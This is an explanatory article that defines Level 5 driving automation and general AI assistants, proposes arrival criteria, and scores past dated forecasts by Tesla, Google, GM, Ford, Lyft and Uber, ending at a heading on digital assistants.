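# When Level 5 self-driving cars and general AI assistants will arrive, and how past forecasts of them have fared

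## What Level 5 driving and a general AI assistant are, and what counts as arrival

A self-driving car is a road vehicle whose hardware and software do the driving a person would otherwise do. A general AI assistant is software that carries out varied everyday tasks across many applications when a person asks in ordinary language. If a user asks for a later flight, for example, it changes the booking, moves the meetings that now clash and sends the new receipt to the user's employer.

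For more than a decade, companies, researchers and commentators have predicted when self-driving cars and general AI assistants will arrive. Forecasts for cars usually refer, loosely or exactly, to Level 5, the top of a scale that engineers use for driving automation. Forecasts for assistants refer to no such scale, and two forecasters can use the same word for products that would arrive ten years apart. Anyone judging or making such a forecast must first decide what would count as arrival.

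### The six levels of driving automation

The scale for cars comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), known in the industry as J3016. SAE is an association of engineers in the car, truck and aerospace industries. It first issued J3016 in January 2014 and published the current edition in September 2026. That edition adds new short descriptions of the levels, but SAE warns that the full definitions, not the short ones, determine a system's level. The 2021 edition explains the reasoning at length, and the new descriptions keep the same boundaries between levels.

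Each level divides the work of driving between a person and a driving system. This work consists of steering, speeding up and slowing down, watching and reacting to the road and everything on it, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to other people. It doesn't include choosing the destination. A separate job, the fallback, is to deal with the situation when something breaks or the car reaches the limit of the conditions it can handle.

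| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who is the fallback | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Person | Person | Person | Wherever a person can drive |
| 1 | System does one, person does the other | Person | Person | Stated conditions |
| 2 | System | Person | Person | Stated conditions |
| 3 | System | System | Person, after an alert or an evident malfunction | Stated conditions |
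| 4 | System | System | System | Stated conditions |
| 5 | System | System | System | Wherever and whenever a typical driver could drive |

Level 2 is the most capable form of driver assistance. The system steers and brakes but cannot recognise some events, so the driver has to watch throughout and step in without waiting for a warning. At Level 3 the person may stop watching but must stay able to drive. When the system reaches its limits, it alerts the person and keeps driving for at least several seconds while they take over.

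Level 4 removes that duty. Suppose the person in the driver's seat falls asleep while a Level 4 motorway feature is driving. As the motorway ends, the car prompts the sleeper to take over. If the sleeper doesn't respond, the car brings itself to a safe stop, which J3016 calls a minimal risk condition. With a Level 3 feature, the sleeper would have been neglecting a duty, and the car might have had no better option than to stop in its lane. Newly Possible's plain-language guide, *Driving Automation Definitions*, distinguishes features that may prompt a person to drive in order to stay safe from those that may do so only in order to reach the destination.

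### What separates Level 5 from Level 4

Levels 4 and 5 give the system exactly the same work. They differ only in the last column of the table, the operating domain: the places, roads, speeds, weather and hours for which the maker has designed the system. (J3016 has the longer term "operational design domain".)

An operating domain can be very narrow. SAE International's 2021 examples include a vehicle that works only on one military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles an hour, and a truck that runs by day on a single route from a seaport to a warehouse 30 miles away. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have been Level 4 for decades, and they are comparatively easy to engineer because nothing gets in their way. A Level 3 system that copes with mixed traffic and bad weather on open roads is harder to build, despite its lower number. The levels are categories and do not rank one technology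 above another.

Level 5 has no operating domain in this sense. Under the 2021 test, the car must be able to drive anywhere on the roads of its region of the world, in all conditions in which a typically skilled driver could reasonably drive an ordinary car. That includes driving at night on an unlit farm road in sleet, or in a city the car's maker has never mapped.

Even specialists, nevertheless, tend to call any car that needs no human a Level 5 car. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (Perrone, 2024) equates Level 5 with removing human drivers from the driving task entirely. Paul Perrone, who heads a company that builds self-driving systems, applies the right test in the next sentence, where he notes that no Level 5 system works on all roads in all weather. *Scenarios for the Deployment of Automated Vehicles in Europe* (Duboz, Raileanu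 and colleagues, 2025), a forecasting paper written mostly by staff of the European Commission's research centre, makes a more consequential error. It says that both Level 4 and Level 5 systems can drive under all conditions, and it describes the driver as a passenger from Level 3 upward. Both statements contradict the standard the paper cites, in which Level 4 works under stated conditions and the person in a Level 3 car remains the fallback. Anyone who takes a "Level 4" or "Level 5" date from the literature should therefore check what the level means in that source.

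The distinction between Level 4 and Level 5 matters most to people who cannot drive. SAE International used them to explain why a slow driverless vehicle in one city centre should not be called "full automation". A blind person who lives inside the service area of a Level 4 taxi can travel anywhere within that area, but would need a Level 5 car to make every trip that a neighbour with a licence can make.

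Sceptics sometimes set the bar too high by including things that Level 5 does not require. The car need not drive in conditions that no human could handle, such as a white-out, a flooded road or glare ice, and may pull over and wait instead. A car that can handle every road in the United States still counts if legal or business reasons keep it out of Canada and Mexico. A Level 5 car may have a steering wheel, since one of the standard's examples is a family car that a person could drive but that its owner sends to the airport by itself to collect relatives. It may also use remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere provides information the car requests or suggests a path, but does not steer.

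A Level 5 car, by contrast, must be able to drive in a city whose traffic lights have failed. On 20 December 2025 a long power cut darkened signals across much of San Francisco. The local rule is to treat a dark signal as a stop sign, and drivers who do not know the rule tend to do that anyway. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, describes intersections full of stationary cars belonging to Waymo, Google's driverless taxi company, which paused its service in the area. A Level 4 operator may pause service in such conditions, but a car that had to stop driving because its system could not cope with them would fall short of Level 5.

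### Why a level alone cannot settle a forecast

A forecast of "Level 5 by 2035" cannot rely on the J3016 standard alone to define arrival, because the manufacturer assigns the level based on what it designed the system to do. In SAE International's view, no complete set of tests could establish a system's level from outside. A system designed for Level 5 would not drop to Level 4 merely because it met one road it could not handle.

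Prototypes are also classified by the level intended for the finished product. If that is Level 4, a test car counts as Level 4 even with an engineer behind the wheel, ready to take over. A company can therefore truthfully announce a "Level 4 vehicle" long before any member of the public rides in one alone.

The definition also does not set an acceptable crash rate. SAE International states in the 2026 edition that J3016 is not a safety standard. Governments write safety standards separately. China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reports that China has issued a mandatory national one. A forecaster who wants "Level 5" to include being at least as safe as a human driver has to add that requirement.

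The scale itself may cause some of the confusion. *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (2026), a journal article on how well J3016 serves its users, finds that the clarity it offers doesn't match what people understand, and that the topics it covers don't match what they need. The article also acknowledges that a clearly better scheme is hard to propose.

### Why assistants have no such scale

AI assistants have no counterpart to J3016 in general use, because their work differs from driving in three ways. Driving is a single task whose parts an engineer can list. It takes place on public roads, and a system can be compared with hundreds of millions of licensed drivers. Everyday office and household work has no closed list of parts. It takes place in other companies' software, where each application has its own login, layout and rules about automated access. It also has no "typically skilled" human to compare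 an assistant with, because someone who is good at tax forms may be bad at planning a wedding.

Cars and assistants also differ in how safely they can stop when something goes wrong. The line between Levels 3 and 4 assumes that a car in trouble can usually stop, and that a stopped car is usually safe. Stopping is often the right move for an assistant that hasn't done anything yet, but it doesn't help after the assistant has paid the wrong invoice or sent a private message to a whole department.

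There is no scale for general AI assistants, only definitions that vary along four dimensions. One is the range of tasks, which may be programming alone or may also include travel and insurance claims. Another is access, meaning which applications the software can open and whether it may act in them or only read. An assistant without access to its user's bank cannot pay a bill, however good its judgement.

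The share of tasks that an assistant completes without correction is the easiest dimension to measure, but also the easiest to inflate by choosing favorable tasks. Benchmarks help by fixing the list of tasks. GAIA, for instance, is a set of questions that take several steps and tools to answer, though answering a question still falls short of running an errand in someone's own accounts.

Supervision is the dimension that most resembles the SAE levels. A user may approve every step, check only the finished work, or hear about a task only when something has gone wrong. The last two dimensions interact. An assistant that gets 95 tasks in 100 right and flags the other five can save its user more time than one that gets 98 right but doesn't flag the other two, because the second assistant's user has to check all 100.

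In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who once led the AI work on Tesla's driver assistance, told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that what others were calling the year of agents would more likely be a decade. In the plainest sense, an agent is an AI model that takes a series of actions with software tools to reach a goal. The developer Simon Willison had accepted only the day before that 2025 was the year of agents, and in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025) he looked for the reason they disagreed.

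Karpathy and Willison defined "agent" differently. Karpathy had in mind something like an employee or an intern that could be given the work people now do. He said the products of the time were not intelligent enough and lacked the ability to handle more kinds of input than text, competent use of a computer, and a memory that retains what somebody has told it. He thought those problems would take about ten years to solve. Willison meant programs that write code by running tools in a loop, and he pointed out that these already existed and were very good. He agreed that agents able to replace a person and learn continually would not appear in 2025.

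On the four dimensions, Karpathy's definition required a wide range, general access and little supervision, plus learning on the job, while Willison's required only one field and one set of tools. They also differed slightly about the share of tasks done well. Karpathy had found coding agents good at boilerplate, the standard code common on the internet, but unhelpful on an unusual project of his own, where they kept mistaking his code for something more conventional. The definitions made a much larger difference, because the forecast "Agents will arrive in 2025" was correct by Willison's definition but, if Karpathy is right, a decade too early by his.

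### Writing an arrival criterion

A forecast needs an arrival criterion, written down before the predicted date, that specifies what must be observed, where, and by whom. "Level 5 cars by 2035" can be a starting point to which those details are added.

Level 5 is a capability, which can't be observed directly, so the criterion for its arrival should name an observable event, such as a sale. It should specify a country, a quantity and a duration, so that a single car at a trade fair doesn't count. It should rule out remote drivers and safety monitors (company employees in the car who can stop it or take over). It should also include the exemptions for white-outs, floods, ice and borders, so that nobody can dispute them later. Because the maker assigns the level, somebody else should judge whether the criterion has been met. If the forecaster cares about safety, the criterion should also include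 a crash rate.

One version that meets these points is: "By 31 December 2035, at least 1,000 private buyers in one country have had, for 90 days, a car that its maker sells for unsupervised use on every public road there, at any hour and in any weather a typical driver could manage. Nobody drives these cars remotely. An independent testing body has tested a sample of them on roads it chose, and their rate of police-reported crashes is no higher than that of human drivers on similar roads." The wording is clumsy, and another forecaster might choose different numbers, but it is important to choose them in advance.

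No single criterion for arrival suits every purpose, since a city planner cares about taxis and a carmaker's investor cares about sales. It is more useful to list milestones in order and say which one a forecast is about.

| Rung | What somebody must observe | SAE level |
|---|---|---|
| Single ride | One passenger travels between two addresses on open public roads. There is no safety monitor aboard and no remote driver. | 4 |
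| City service | For 90 days running, any adult can book and pay for such a ride within a published area of one city. | 4 |
| All-season service | For a full year, the public can book such rides in at least 20 metropolitan areas, five of them with regular snow, and the operator publishes every closure. | 4 |
| Private motorway car | A private buyer takes delivery of a car that drives itself on motorways while the person in the driver's seat sleeps, with the maker's written permission. | 4 |
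| Private door-to-door car | A private buyer's car makes whole trips with no licensed driver aboard, on most public roads of one country. The maker still excludes some roads or weather. | 4 |
| Anywhere car | A private buyer takes delivery of a car without steering wheel or pedals, which the maker sells for every public road in the country, at any hour and in any weather a typical driver could manage. | 5 |

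These events may not happen in the order of the rows. A carmaker might well sell the motorway car before any taxi company can operate in snow. The bottom row requires a car with no steering wheel, which is stricter than J3016, since that standard allows a Level 5 car to have one. A missing steering wheel does not by itself show that a car is Level 5, because many campus shuttles have no controls and are Level 4. The row includes this requirement because a buyer without controls cannot act as the fallback, so any gap between what the maker promised and what the car can do will quickly show up as stranded cars.

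Waymo's early public service shows why a bet on whether self-driving cars have arrived needs to specify a rung on the ladder. Without one, both sides could claim to have won. In an article on the 2021 edition of the SAE levels, The Robot Report, a trade publication, noted that anybody in metropolitan Phoenix could take a fully driverless ride, so self-driving cars had arrived on the city-service rung. The same article pointed out that nobody could buy a car with Waymo's system in it, so they had not arrived for any of the three kinds of private car. They had not arrived on the all-season rung either, because Phoenix is nearly always sunny and gets no snow.

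### How "self-driving car" came to mean a taxi

The public now, in effect, uses "self-driving car" to mean a different level of automation. Brooks, who scores his own dated predictions every January, recalls that the term originally covered any car that could operate with no driver on board and no remote driver supplying control inputs. People pictured a family car that would go where its owners told it to, without any of them having to drive. By January 2026, he writes, the term referred to taxi services that feel like Uber or Lyft but have no one in the driver's seat.

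Companies that ran such services, including Cruise, Waymo and Zoox, brought the change about, and none of these three sold family cars. Cruise, owned by General Motors, was by Brooks's account the first with a regular service in the downtown of a major city, San Francisco. General Motors suspended the service in late 2023, after a Cruise car dragged a person whom another vehicle had just hit, and disbanded Cruise in December 2024. That left Waymo the clear leader at the start of 2026, with Amazon's Zoox a distant second.

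SAE International advised against the term "self-driving" in 2021 because writers were using it for cars with no driver present, cars in which no user was driving, and cars in which a system did any part of the driving. The third use includes cars with ordinary driver assistance.

The shift from private cars to taxis makes old forecasts harder to score, because a taxi is in several respects the easier product. Its operator chooses the streets, cleans the sensors every night, keeps staff on call and can withdraw the whole fleet in bad weather. The owner of a private car caught in snow two hundred miles from home has none of this support. It is therefore fair to judge a forecast by the product it predicted, so a taxi service opening in Phoenix does not fulfil a forecast about family cars, and a forecast about taxis can be right even if no showroom sells a self-driving car. If the original wording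 doesn't specify the product, the fair approach is to score the forecast against both and report both results.

### A ladder for assistants

No term for assistants has changed meaning that clearly, but the exchange between Karpathy and Willison suggests that "agent" could come to mean whatever the companies manage to sell. A second scale of levels guards against this.

| Rung | What somebody must observe |
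|---|---|
| Single errand | An assistant completes one errand of several steps in a live application, from one request and without correction. An outside observer picks the errand. |
| Agent for one trade | Customers can buy a product that finishes most tasks on a published list from one field, such as programming. A person checks the results. |
| Supervised assistant | Ordinary users hand over 100 everyday tasks across ten unrelated applications, among them email, a calendar, a bank and a shop. The assistant finishes 90 without correction. Users approve every payment and message. |
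| Unsupervised assistant | On a similar list the assistant finishes 99 of 100. Users approve nothing in advance and answer only such questions as a human assistant would also ask. |
| Assistant that learns the job | The assistant serves the same person for six months, and corrections from the first month still hold in the sixth without a reminder. |
| Stand-in for an employee | Employers who used to hire people as assistants give at least half of those posts, with the same range of duties, to software. |

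Willison's coding agents belong in the one-trade row of the table, while Karpathy's intern has to meet the last two rows. When forecasters write "general AI assistant", they could mean anything from the supervised assistant to the bottom row, so a predicted date is of little use unless the forecaster specifies which row it refers to.

If an assistant completes 90 of every 100 tasks, a user who gives it 20 tasks a week will see about two failures a week, and a prudent user will keep checking everything. Raising the rate to 99 of every 100 cuts that to about one failure every five weeks.

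### Four terms for scoring a date

With a criterion for arrival, we can calculate a forecast's lead time and slip. *Lead time* is the interval between the day someone makes a forecast and the predicted date. Karpathy's "about a decade", from October 2025, has a lead time of ten years. *Slip* is the interval between the predicted date and the date the event happened, or the present if it has not happened. A December 2016 forecast that the anywhere car would arrive by December 2020 had a lead time of four years, and in December 2026 its slip is six years and still growing.

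The *median forecast* is the date that divides a group of forecasts in half, with as many earlier as later. (For one person who gives probabilities, it is the date by which that person thinks the event as likely as not to have happened.)

The *base rate* is the share of similar past forecasts that came true on time, and it depends on the choice of rung more than the other three do. Duboz and colleagues cite a literature review by Agrawal and others, according to which none of the earlier predictions about Levels 3 to 5 had come true by September 2022. Taken at face value, that makes the base rate zero. But the public could already ride in a Level 4 taxi in Phoenix by then, so the rate can be zero only if the forecasters had predicted more than a service in one city, or an earlier start.

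## Scoring the dates companies gave for self-driving cars

Scoring an old forecast requires six entries: the exact words, the day somebody said them, the date named, the arrival criterion, the outcome and the slip. For example, on 21 December 2015 Fortune published an interview in which Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, expected "complete autonomy in approximately two years". That makes the date named 21 December 2017. Musk gave no arrival criterion, but "complete" autonomy most naturally means the anywhere car, or at least the private door-to-door car. Tesla has sold neither, so as of 5 December 2026 the slip is at least eight years and eleven months.

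Many forecasts can be scored in more than one way, so it is best to set the rules before looking at the outcomes. Below, a forecast for "next year" is due on the last day of that year, the most generous reading. If the speaker allows extra time for regulators, the later date counts. A forecast that partly comes true has its own category.

### Musk's dates from 2013 to 2026

Musk has publicly given an unusually large number of dates, all about one company's cars. Between September 2013 and January 2026, he made at least 37 dated statements about automated driving in interviews, on stage, on social media and on earnings calls. Eight of them show the range.

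| When and where | What Musk forecast | Date named | Outcome | Slip by 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015, Fortune interview | Complete autonomy | December 2017 | Missed | At least 8 years 11 months |
| April 2017, TED conference | A driver can sleep at the wheel | About April 2019 | Missed | At least 7 years 7 months |
| April 2019, Tesla's investor day on autonomy | Over a million robotaxis on the road | December 2020 | Missed | At least 5 years 11 months |
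| July 2020, message to a Shanghai conference | Basic functionality for Level 5 | December 2020 | Missed | At least 5 years 11 months |
| January 2025, earnings call | A paid, unsupervised service in Austin, Texas | June 2025 | Partly met | Under 10 months |
| June 2025, social media | A Tesla drives itself from the factory to its buyer | 28 June 2025 | Met | None |
| July 2025, earnings call | Driverless taxis for about half the US population | December 2025 | Missed | At least 11 months |
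| January 2026, earnings call | Production of the Cybercab begins | April 2026 | Met | None |

Three of the 37 statements fall due on 31 December 2026. Of the other 34, three (9 percent) came true on time, three came true in part and 28 did not come true. Counting the partial successes in full raises the share to 18 percent. The median lead time is 11 months.

| Statements made in | Number | Median lead time | Met | Partly met | Missed | Still open |
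|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–2016 | 9 | 24 months | 0 | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| 2017–2020 | 9 | 10 months | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 2021–2024 | 9 | 8 months | 1 | 1 | 7 | 0 |
| 2025–January 2026 | 10 | 5 months | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |

The lead time shrank from two years to five months, which would be encouraging if the target date had not moved. In December 2015, Musk's date was December 2017. *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* (Lambert, 2026) reports that in October 2026, Tesla's date for unsupervised driving in customers' cars was the second quarter of 2027. ("FSD" is Full Self-Driving, Tesla's name for a package that is still driver assistance in customers' cars.) Over almost eleven years, the date moved back by nine and a half years, or about ten and a half months per year.

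Even that comparison makes the forecasts look better than they were, because the product became more limited in the meantime. On the October call, Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, described owners adding their cars to a taxi fleet that Tesla manages. A car in that scheme would drive itself only where Tesla's Robotaxi service already runs, which is far more limited than a car whose owner can sleep through any journey.

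The 9 percent describes Musk's record, not the chance that his next forecast will come true. Many of the 28 misses repeat one claim with a new year, so they are not 28 separate tests. People also collect broken promises more diligently than kept ones.

### What came true, and what half came true

All three statements that came true concern making or delivering a car. Two are about the Cybercab, a taxi without a steering wheel or pedals. In October 2024 Musk expected to be producing it in 2026, and in January 2026 he said production would start in April. It began that month, slowly. The third is about a Model Y that drove about 15 miles from the Austin factory to its buyer's home in June 2025 with nobody aboard. Tesla then put the car back on supervised software, so the buyer did not own a driverless car.

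Two of the partial successes depend on how the scorer interprets the forecast's wording. In October 2014 Musk said that a Tesla would probably drive 90 percent of its owner's miles on autopilot the following year, and in October 2015 Tesla released driver assistance for motorways. In August 2022 he hoped for "self-driving in wide release" by December. That November Tesla opened its Full Self-Driving beta to every buyer of the package in North America, which fulfils the forecast if the product's name is enough for it to count as self-driving.

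The Austin launch deserves more credit. Musk had promised a paid, unsupervised service there in June 2025, and Tesla opened a paid service on 22 June. Tesla also kept to the scale Musk had given in April. Fortune (2025) reported that he had said 10 to 20 cars on the first day, and that there were about a dozen a month after the launch. But a safety monitor sat in the front passenger seat and Tesla had invited the riders, so the launch did not reach even the single-ride rung. Tesla was giving rides without a monitor by April 2026 at the latest. A slip of less than ten months is short compared with those of Musk's earlier forecasts.

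Tesla's expansion went worse. In July 2025, Musk expected driverless taxis to reach about half the US population by December, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla’s Robotaxis Are Nowhere Near Musk’s Outlandish Vision* (2026). Quartz's *Tesla’s record quarter comes with a cost* reports that by October the December target was "about eight to 10 metro areas", with no safety drivers in large parts of Austin. Brooks writes that Musk also spoke that month of having 500 cars in Austin by the end of the year, and in November of doubling the fleet, which would have brought it to about 60.

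In January 2026 Tesla made a more specific forecast in an investor presentation, which listed seven metropolitan areas the service would reach by the end of June: Dallas, Houston, Phoenix, Miami, Orlando, Tampa and Las Vegas. A Reuters report carried by The Standard found that Tesla had reached five of the seven three weeks after the deadline, two of them only on the day before its earnings call. Tesla's own update to shareholders, quoted by EVwire, puts the start of unsupervised rides in Miami, Orlando and Tampa in July, so Tesla had reached only two of the seven by 30 June. The service often covered only outlying districts, and Reuters found long waits in Dallas and Houston and sometimes no cars at all. Still, three of the five misses were a matter of weeks, which makes this forecast more accurate than Tesla's earlier general promises of autonomy.

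### What falls due on 31 December 2026

The three open statements from the list of 37 share their deadline with several others that Musk or Tesla made on earnings calls.

| Forecast for the end of 2026 | Made | How it stood after the October 2026 call |
|---|---|---|
| Millions of Teslas operating fully autonomously | April 2025 | Far out of reach. In July an analyst on Tesla's call put the robotaxi fleet in the dozens. |
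| Robotaxis in several US cities, contributing meaningfully to Tesla's results | April 2025 | The cities are there. Tesla now expects the significant revenue in 2027. |
| Owners can add their cars to the Robotaxi fleet | July 2025 | Tesla has moved this to about the second quarter of 2027. |
| Fully autonomous cars in a quarter to half of the United States, and in dozens of major cities | January 2026 | Six metropolitan areas have unsupervised rides. |
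| Unsupervised service in "a dozen or so states" | April 2026 | Two states, Texas and Florida. |
| Unsupervised driving in customers' cars | April 2026 | Tesla has moved this to the second quarter of 2027. |
| Cybercabs in customers' hands | October 2026 | Open. |

Tesla could meet the date in the last row by handing a buyer a private car without a steering wheel before New Year, but that would mean little because Tesla would still not have sold a Level 5 car. Dow (2026), in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel*, points out that the buyer would not be able to use the car at all.

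Musk hedged some of these dates. Asked in April when customers' cars would get unsupervised driving, he answered, "I'm just guessing here, but probably in the fourth quarter" (Alvarez, 2026, *FULL TRANSCRIPT*). A fair record includes the "probably", since someone who gives events a 60 percent chance should be wrong four times in ten. In February 2019, by contrast, Musk said that within the year a Tesla would find its owner in a parking lot and drive all the way to the destination without an intervention, and added, "That is not a question mark."

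### Google, GM, Ford, Lyft and Uber

Other companies gave fewer dates and revised them less often, but most of their dates were wrong too.

Google co-founder Sergey Brin said in September 2012 that one could count on one hand the years until ordinary people would experience self-driving cars, which means by September 2017 at the latest. In April 2017 Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving car project, began taking applications from Phoenix residents for rides with an employee at the wheel. It opened rides without an employee to the general public in October 2020. Brin was right if "experience" includes a ride with an employee at the wheel, and three years late if it doesn't.

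General Motors told investors in November 2017 that it expected to run a commercial robotaxi service in dense cities in 2019. Its subsidiary Cruise gave up that date in July 2019 and began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in June 2022, two and a half years late. The service lasted less than a year and a half.

Ford announced in August 2016 that it would have a Level 4 taxi without a steering wheel or pedals in high-volume commercial operation in 2021. The forecast was well specified, with a level, a use and a year. Ford stopped funding Argo AI, the company developing the system, in October 2022, and the taxi is now at least four years and eleven months late.

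Lyft's co-founder John Zimmer wrote in September 2016 that fully autonomous cars would provide most of Lyft's rides within five years. In April 2021, five months before that deadline, Lyft agreed to sell its self-driving division, Level 5.

Uber's forecast is valuable because Uber did not publish it. Court papers made public in 2019 show that in 2016 the company projected 75,000 autonomous vehicles by 2019 and driverless taxis in 13 cities by 2022. In December 2020 it agreed to sell its self-driving division without having opened a driverless service.

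Waymo has the best record, but its forecasts have been more accurate for city launches than for fleet size. Brooks credits it with meeting its promises, including the launches in Austin and Atlanta that it had announced for 2025. In March 2018, Waymo announced up to 20,000 Jaguar cars in the first two years of production, enough for a million trips a day. By Brooks's figures, it had 1,500 in May 2025.

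Brooks has kept a chart of 20 predictions that major executives made in or around 2017. Eighteen had fallen due by the start of 2026, some of them seven years earlier. None of the 18 had come true, either on time or late, and the executives had withdrawn some of them. Brooks scores strictly, and regards a taxi that calls on remote staff for advice as somewhat less than Level 4. A more lenient scorer might move a few entries from "never" to "late", but would still find none that came true on time.

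Such forecasts may sometimes succeed, even though all 18 of these failed. If each had a 15 percent chance of success and they were independent, all 18 would fail about one time in twenty. They were not independent, because the executives were watching one another and counting on the same technical progress, so the true success rate could be even higher. But a rate near one half is hard to reconcile with 18 failures.

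### Honda's near miss

In June 2017 Honda said it aimed to offer automated driving on motorways in 2020. Japan's transport ministry approved Honda's Level 3 system in November 2020, and the company began leasing the car, a version of its Legend saloon, on 5 March 2021, about two months after the target year ended.

Honda had chosen a much easier product. Its system drove only in congested traffic on expressways, at up to about 50 kilometres an hour, and the person in the driver's seat had to be ready to take over. Japan had already changed its law to allow such cars, so Honda knew which approval it needed. It also limited its risk by making only 100 of them, all for lease.

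Honda was nearly right about a car that drives itself only in traffic jams with a human as fallback, but it was no better than its rivals at forecasting Level 4, which needs no human fallback and isn't limited to traffic jams. It said on the same occasion that it aimed to have the technology for Level 4 by about 2025, and it has not sold a Level 4 car.

### Why the dates were wrong

Money probably influenced these dates. Tesla has sold Full Self-Driving to car buyers since 2016, and a date within a year gives them a reason to pay now. Brooks says the prospect of a personal car that also earns money as a taxi persuaded many people to buy the software. Investors heard the same prospect, and eight of Musk's ten most recent statements on the list came from earnings calls. According to The Standard, Tesla's shares traded in July 2026 at more than 166 times expected earnings, on the promise that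 robotaxis and humanoid robots would become the company's main sources of revenue.

In April 2026 Musk said that cars with Tesla's older computer, Hardware 3, cannot achieve unsupervised driving, because they have an eighth of the newer computer's memory bandwidth. Tesla had sold the package for those cars too. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* that in October the company skipped a question about free upgrades, which ranked fifth among those shareholders had submitted, and answered lower-ranked ones.

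Incentives cannot be the whole explanation, however. Google had no self-driving product to sell in 2012. Uber's projection was internal, although a division seeking a budget can also benefit from an early date. Investors do not always reward promises, either. Tesla's shares opened 9 percent down after the July 2025 call on which Musk forecast service for half the population, though he had also warned of rough quarters ahead.

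Psychologists offer a more forgiving explanation for missed dates. The planning fallacy, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described in the 1970s, is the habit of estimating a project's length by imagining its steps and ignoring how long similar projects took. It affects even people who have nothing to sell. In a 1994 experiment, Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked students when they would finish their theses. The students estimated 34 days on average but took about 55, roughly 60 percent longer.

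Musk's forecast of December 2015 has so far overrun by almost 450 percent, which is a lot to attribute to the planning fallacy alone. The students were also finishing a thesis for the first time, whereas Musk could look back on a growing record of his own forecasts. According to a memo from California's motor vehicle department, made public in May 2021, Tesla's director of Autopilot software told officials that Musk's talk of Level 5 by the end of that year did not match engineering reality. The planning fallacy fits the first few years of forecasts across the industry fairly well. Incentives seem to explain Tesla's later forecasts better, although outsiders can't know what Musk believed.

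Vague wording makes a forecast hard to refute but does little to explain why forecasts fail. "Basic functionality for level five", for example, could mean that a car attempts every manoeuvre, however often it gets one wrong. Yet some of the clearest forecasts, which anyone could check, also failed. In October 2016 Musk gave the end of 2017 as the date for a drive from Los Angeles to New York without a single touch of the controls. In February 2018 he said it would take six months at most. Tesla missed both dates.

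Regulators do not seem to have been the main obstacle, although Musk has often named them as the main uncertainty. In June 2016 he called autonomous driving basically solved and said regulators would need at least another year. In April 2020 he said the million robotaxis still looked on track for that year, and called regulatory approval "the big unknown". But Waymo has offered driverless rides in California under the same rules, while Tesla's service there still has a driver in every car. According to Lambert, Tesla keeps the drivers because it does not want to share the data California requires for systems above Level 2.

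Tesla's own executives have moved away from this explanation. In April 2026 Musk said that "the limiting factor for expansion is really rigorous validation", meaning proof that the cars are safe. In July another executive cited rules that differ from city to city, but the chief financial officer added problems in software and operations. By October, management was saying that the hurdles were not purely regulatory, according to the call summary in AlphaSense's *Tesla Inc Earnings*.

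Regulators matter more for a car without controls, because safety rules assume a driver. The US road safety agency has sent Tesla 21 requests about how it certified that the Cybercab meets federal standards, and gave it until 30 October 2026 to reply, according to 苏 (2026), *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华*, a report on Tencent's news site. That may delay the Cybercab, but it cannot explain why ordinary Teslas with steering wheels did not drive themselves in 2018.

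### The investors' suit

Tesla shareholders sued in February 2023, alleging that the company and Musk had defrauded them by overstating how safe and how close its self-driving technology was. Federal judge Araceli Martinez-Olguin dismissed the case on 30 September 2024 (Insurance Journal, 2024).

According to The Verge's *Tesla wins again as lawsuit challenging Autopilot claims is dismissed*, the judge treated many of Musk's claims as "corporate puffery", a legal term for optimism too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on. Others were "forward-looking statements", which US securities law protects under certain conditions, such as when the company attaches meaningful warnings. She also found that the investors had not shown "deliberate recklessness".

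The investors appealed and lost on 2 December 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Tesla, Elon Musk End Investor Autopilot Accusations on Appeal* (2025) explains that the judges pointed to Tesla's statements that the system needed a fully attentive driver. Given those statements, they reasoned, a fair reading was that Musk had claimed a driver with the technology is safer than one without it, not that the technology alone is safer than a person. The Ninth Circuit's decision, *Oakland County Voluntary Employees' Beneficiary Association v. Tesla Inc* (2025), is an unpublished memorandum, so with narrow exceptions it sets no precedent. Mealey's *9th Circuit Won’t Rehear Case Alleging Tesla Misled About Self-Driving Technology* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the panel refused to rehear the case.

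Neither court found that the dates had been reasonable. The investors had to show that the statements were false and that Musk knew it or was reckless, which is much harder than showing that he missed a date. The first ruling is a reason to be wary of relying on an executive's date, because a company can win in court by arguing that no sensible investor would have taken such talk literally.

In a separate case under California's consumer law, a court has let car buyers sue Tesla as a group over its "self-driving" claims. Tesla is appealing. *Tesla Says Certified Class Did Not Prove Members Saw 'Self-Driving' Claim* (Mealey's, 2026) summarises its brief, which argues that the plaintiff did not show that buyers had been exposed to the claims.

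### Whether ambitious dates speed things up

The companies reply that an ambitious date helps engineers decide what to work on and attracts people and capital that a project with a cautious schedule would lack. Musk admits to being "a little optimistic with time frames", and likes to say that his companies achieve what seemed impossible, but late.

The record of Musk's rocket company offers some support. Brooks, who is critical of Musk's forecasts, concedes that he did not foresee the growth of SpaceX's Falcon 9, which had launched 46 times after eight years and 582 times after sixteen. But the larger Starship had not reached orbit by January 2026, eight years after Brooks began tracking it. Tesla's driverless service is also growing quickly. It had driven 380,000 miles without a monitor in the July 2026 count and nearly two million by the end of September. Elluswamy told analysts in July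 that the growth was exponential and still at an early stage, which made it hard for others to comprehend.

Waymo usually announced a few named cities at a time, and it had driven more than 220 million autonomous miles by the end of March 2026. It also started earlier and had Google's money, so comparing it with other companies is not a clean test of whether ambitious dates speed up progress. An early date may well help a team that treats it as a private target. But a buyer who pays in advance, or a city that plans its parking around self-driving cars, needs an estimate of when the product will probably exist, which a target set to motivate engineers does not provide.

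## Scoring the dates given for digital assistants

Dates for digital assistants tend to be vaguer than dates for self-driving cars. The rules used for the car forecasts still work, with the addition that slip can be negative, when something arrives before the date a sceptic gave for it.

### Knowledge Navigator

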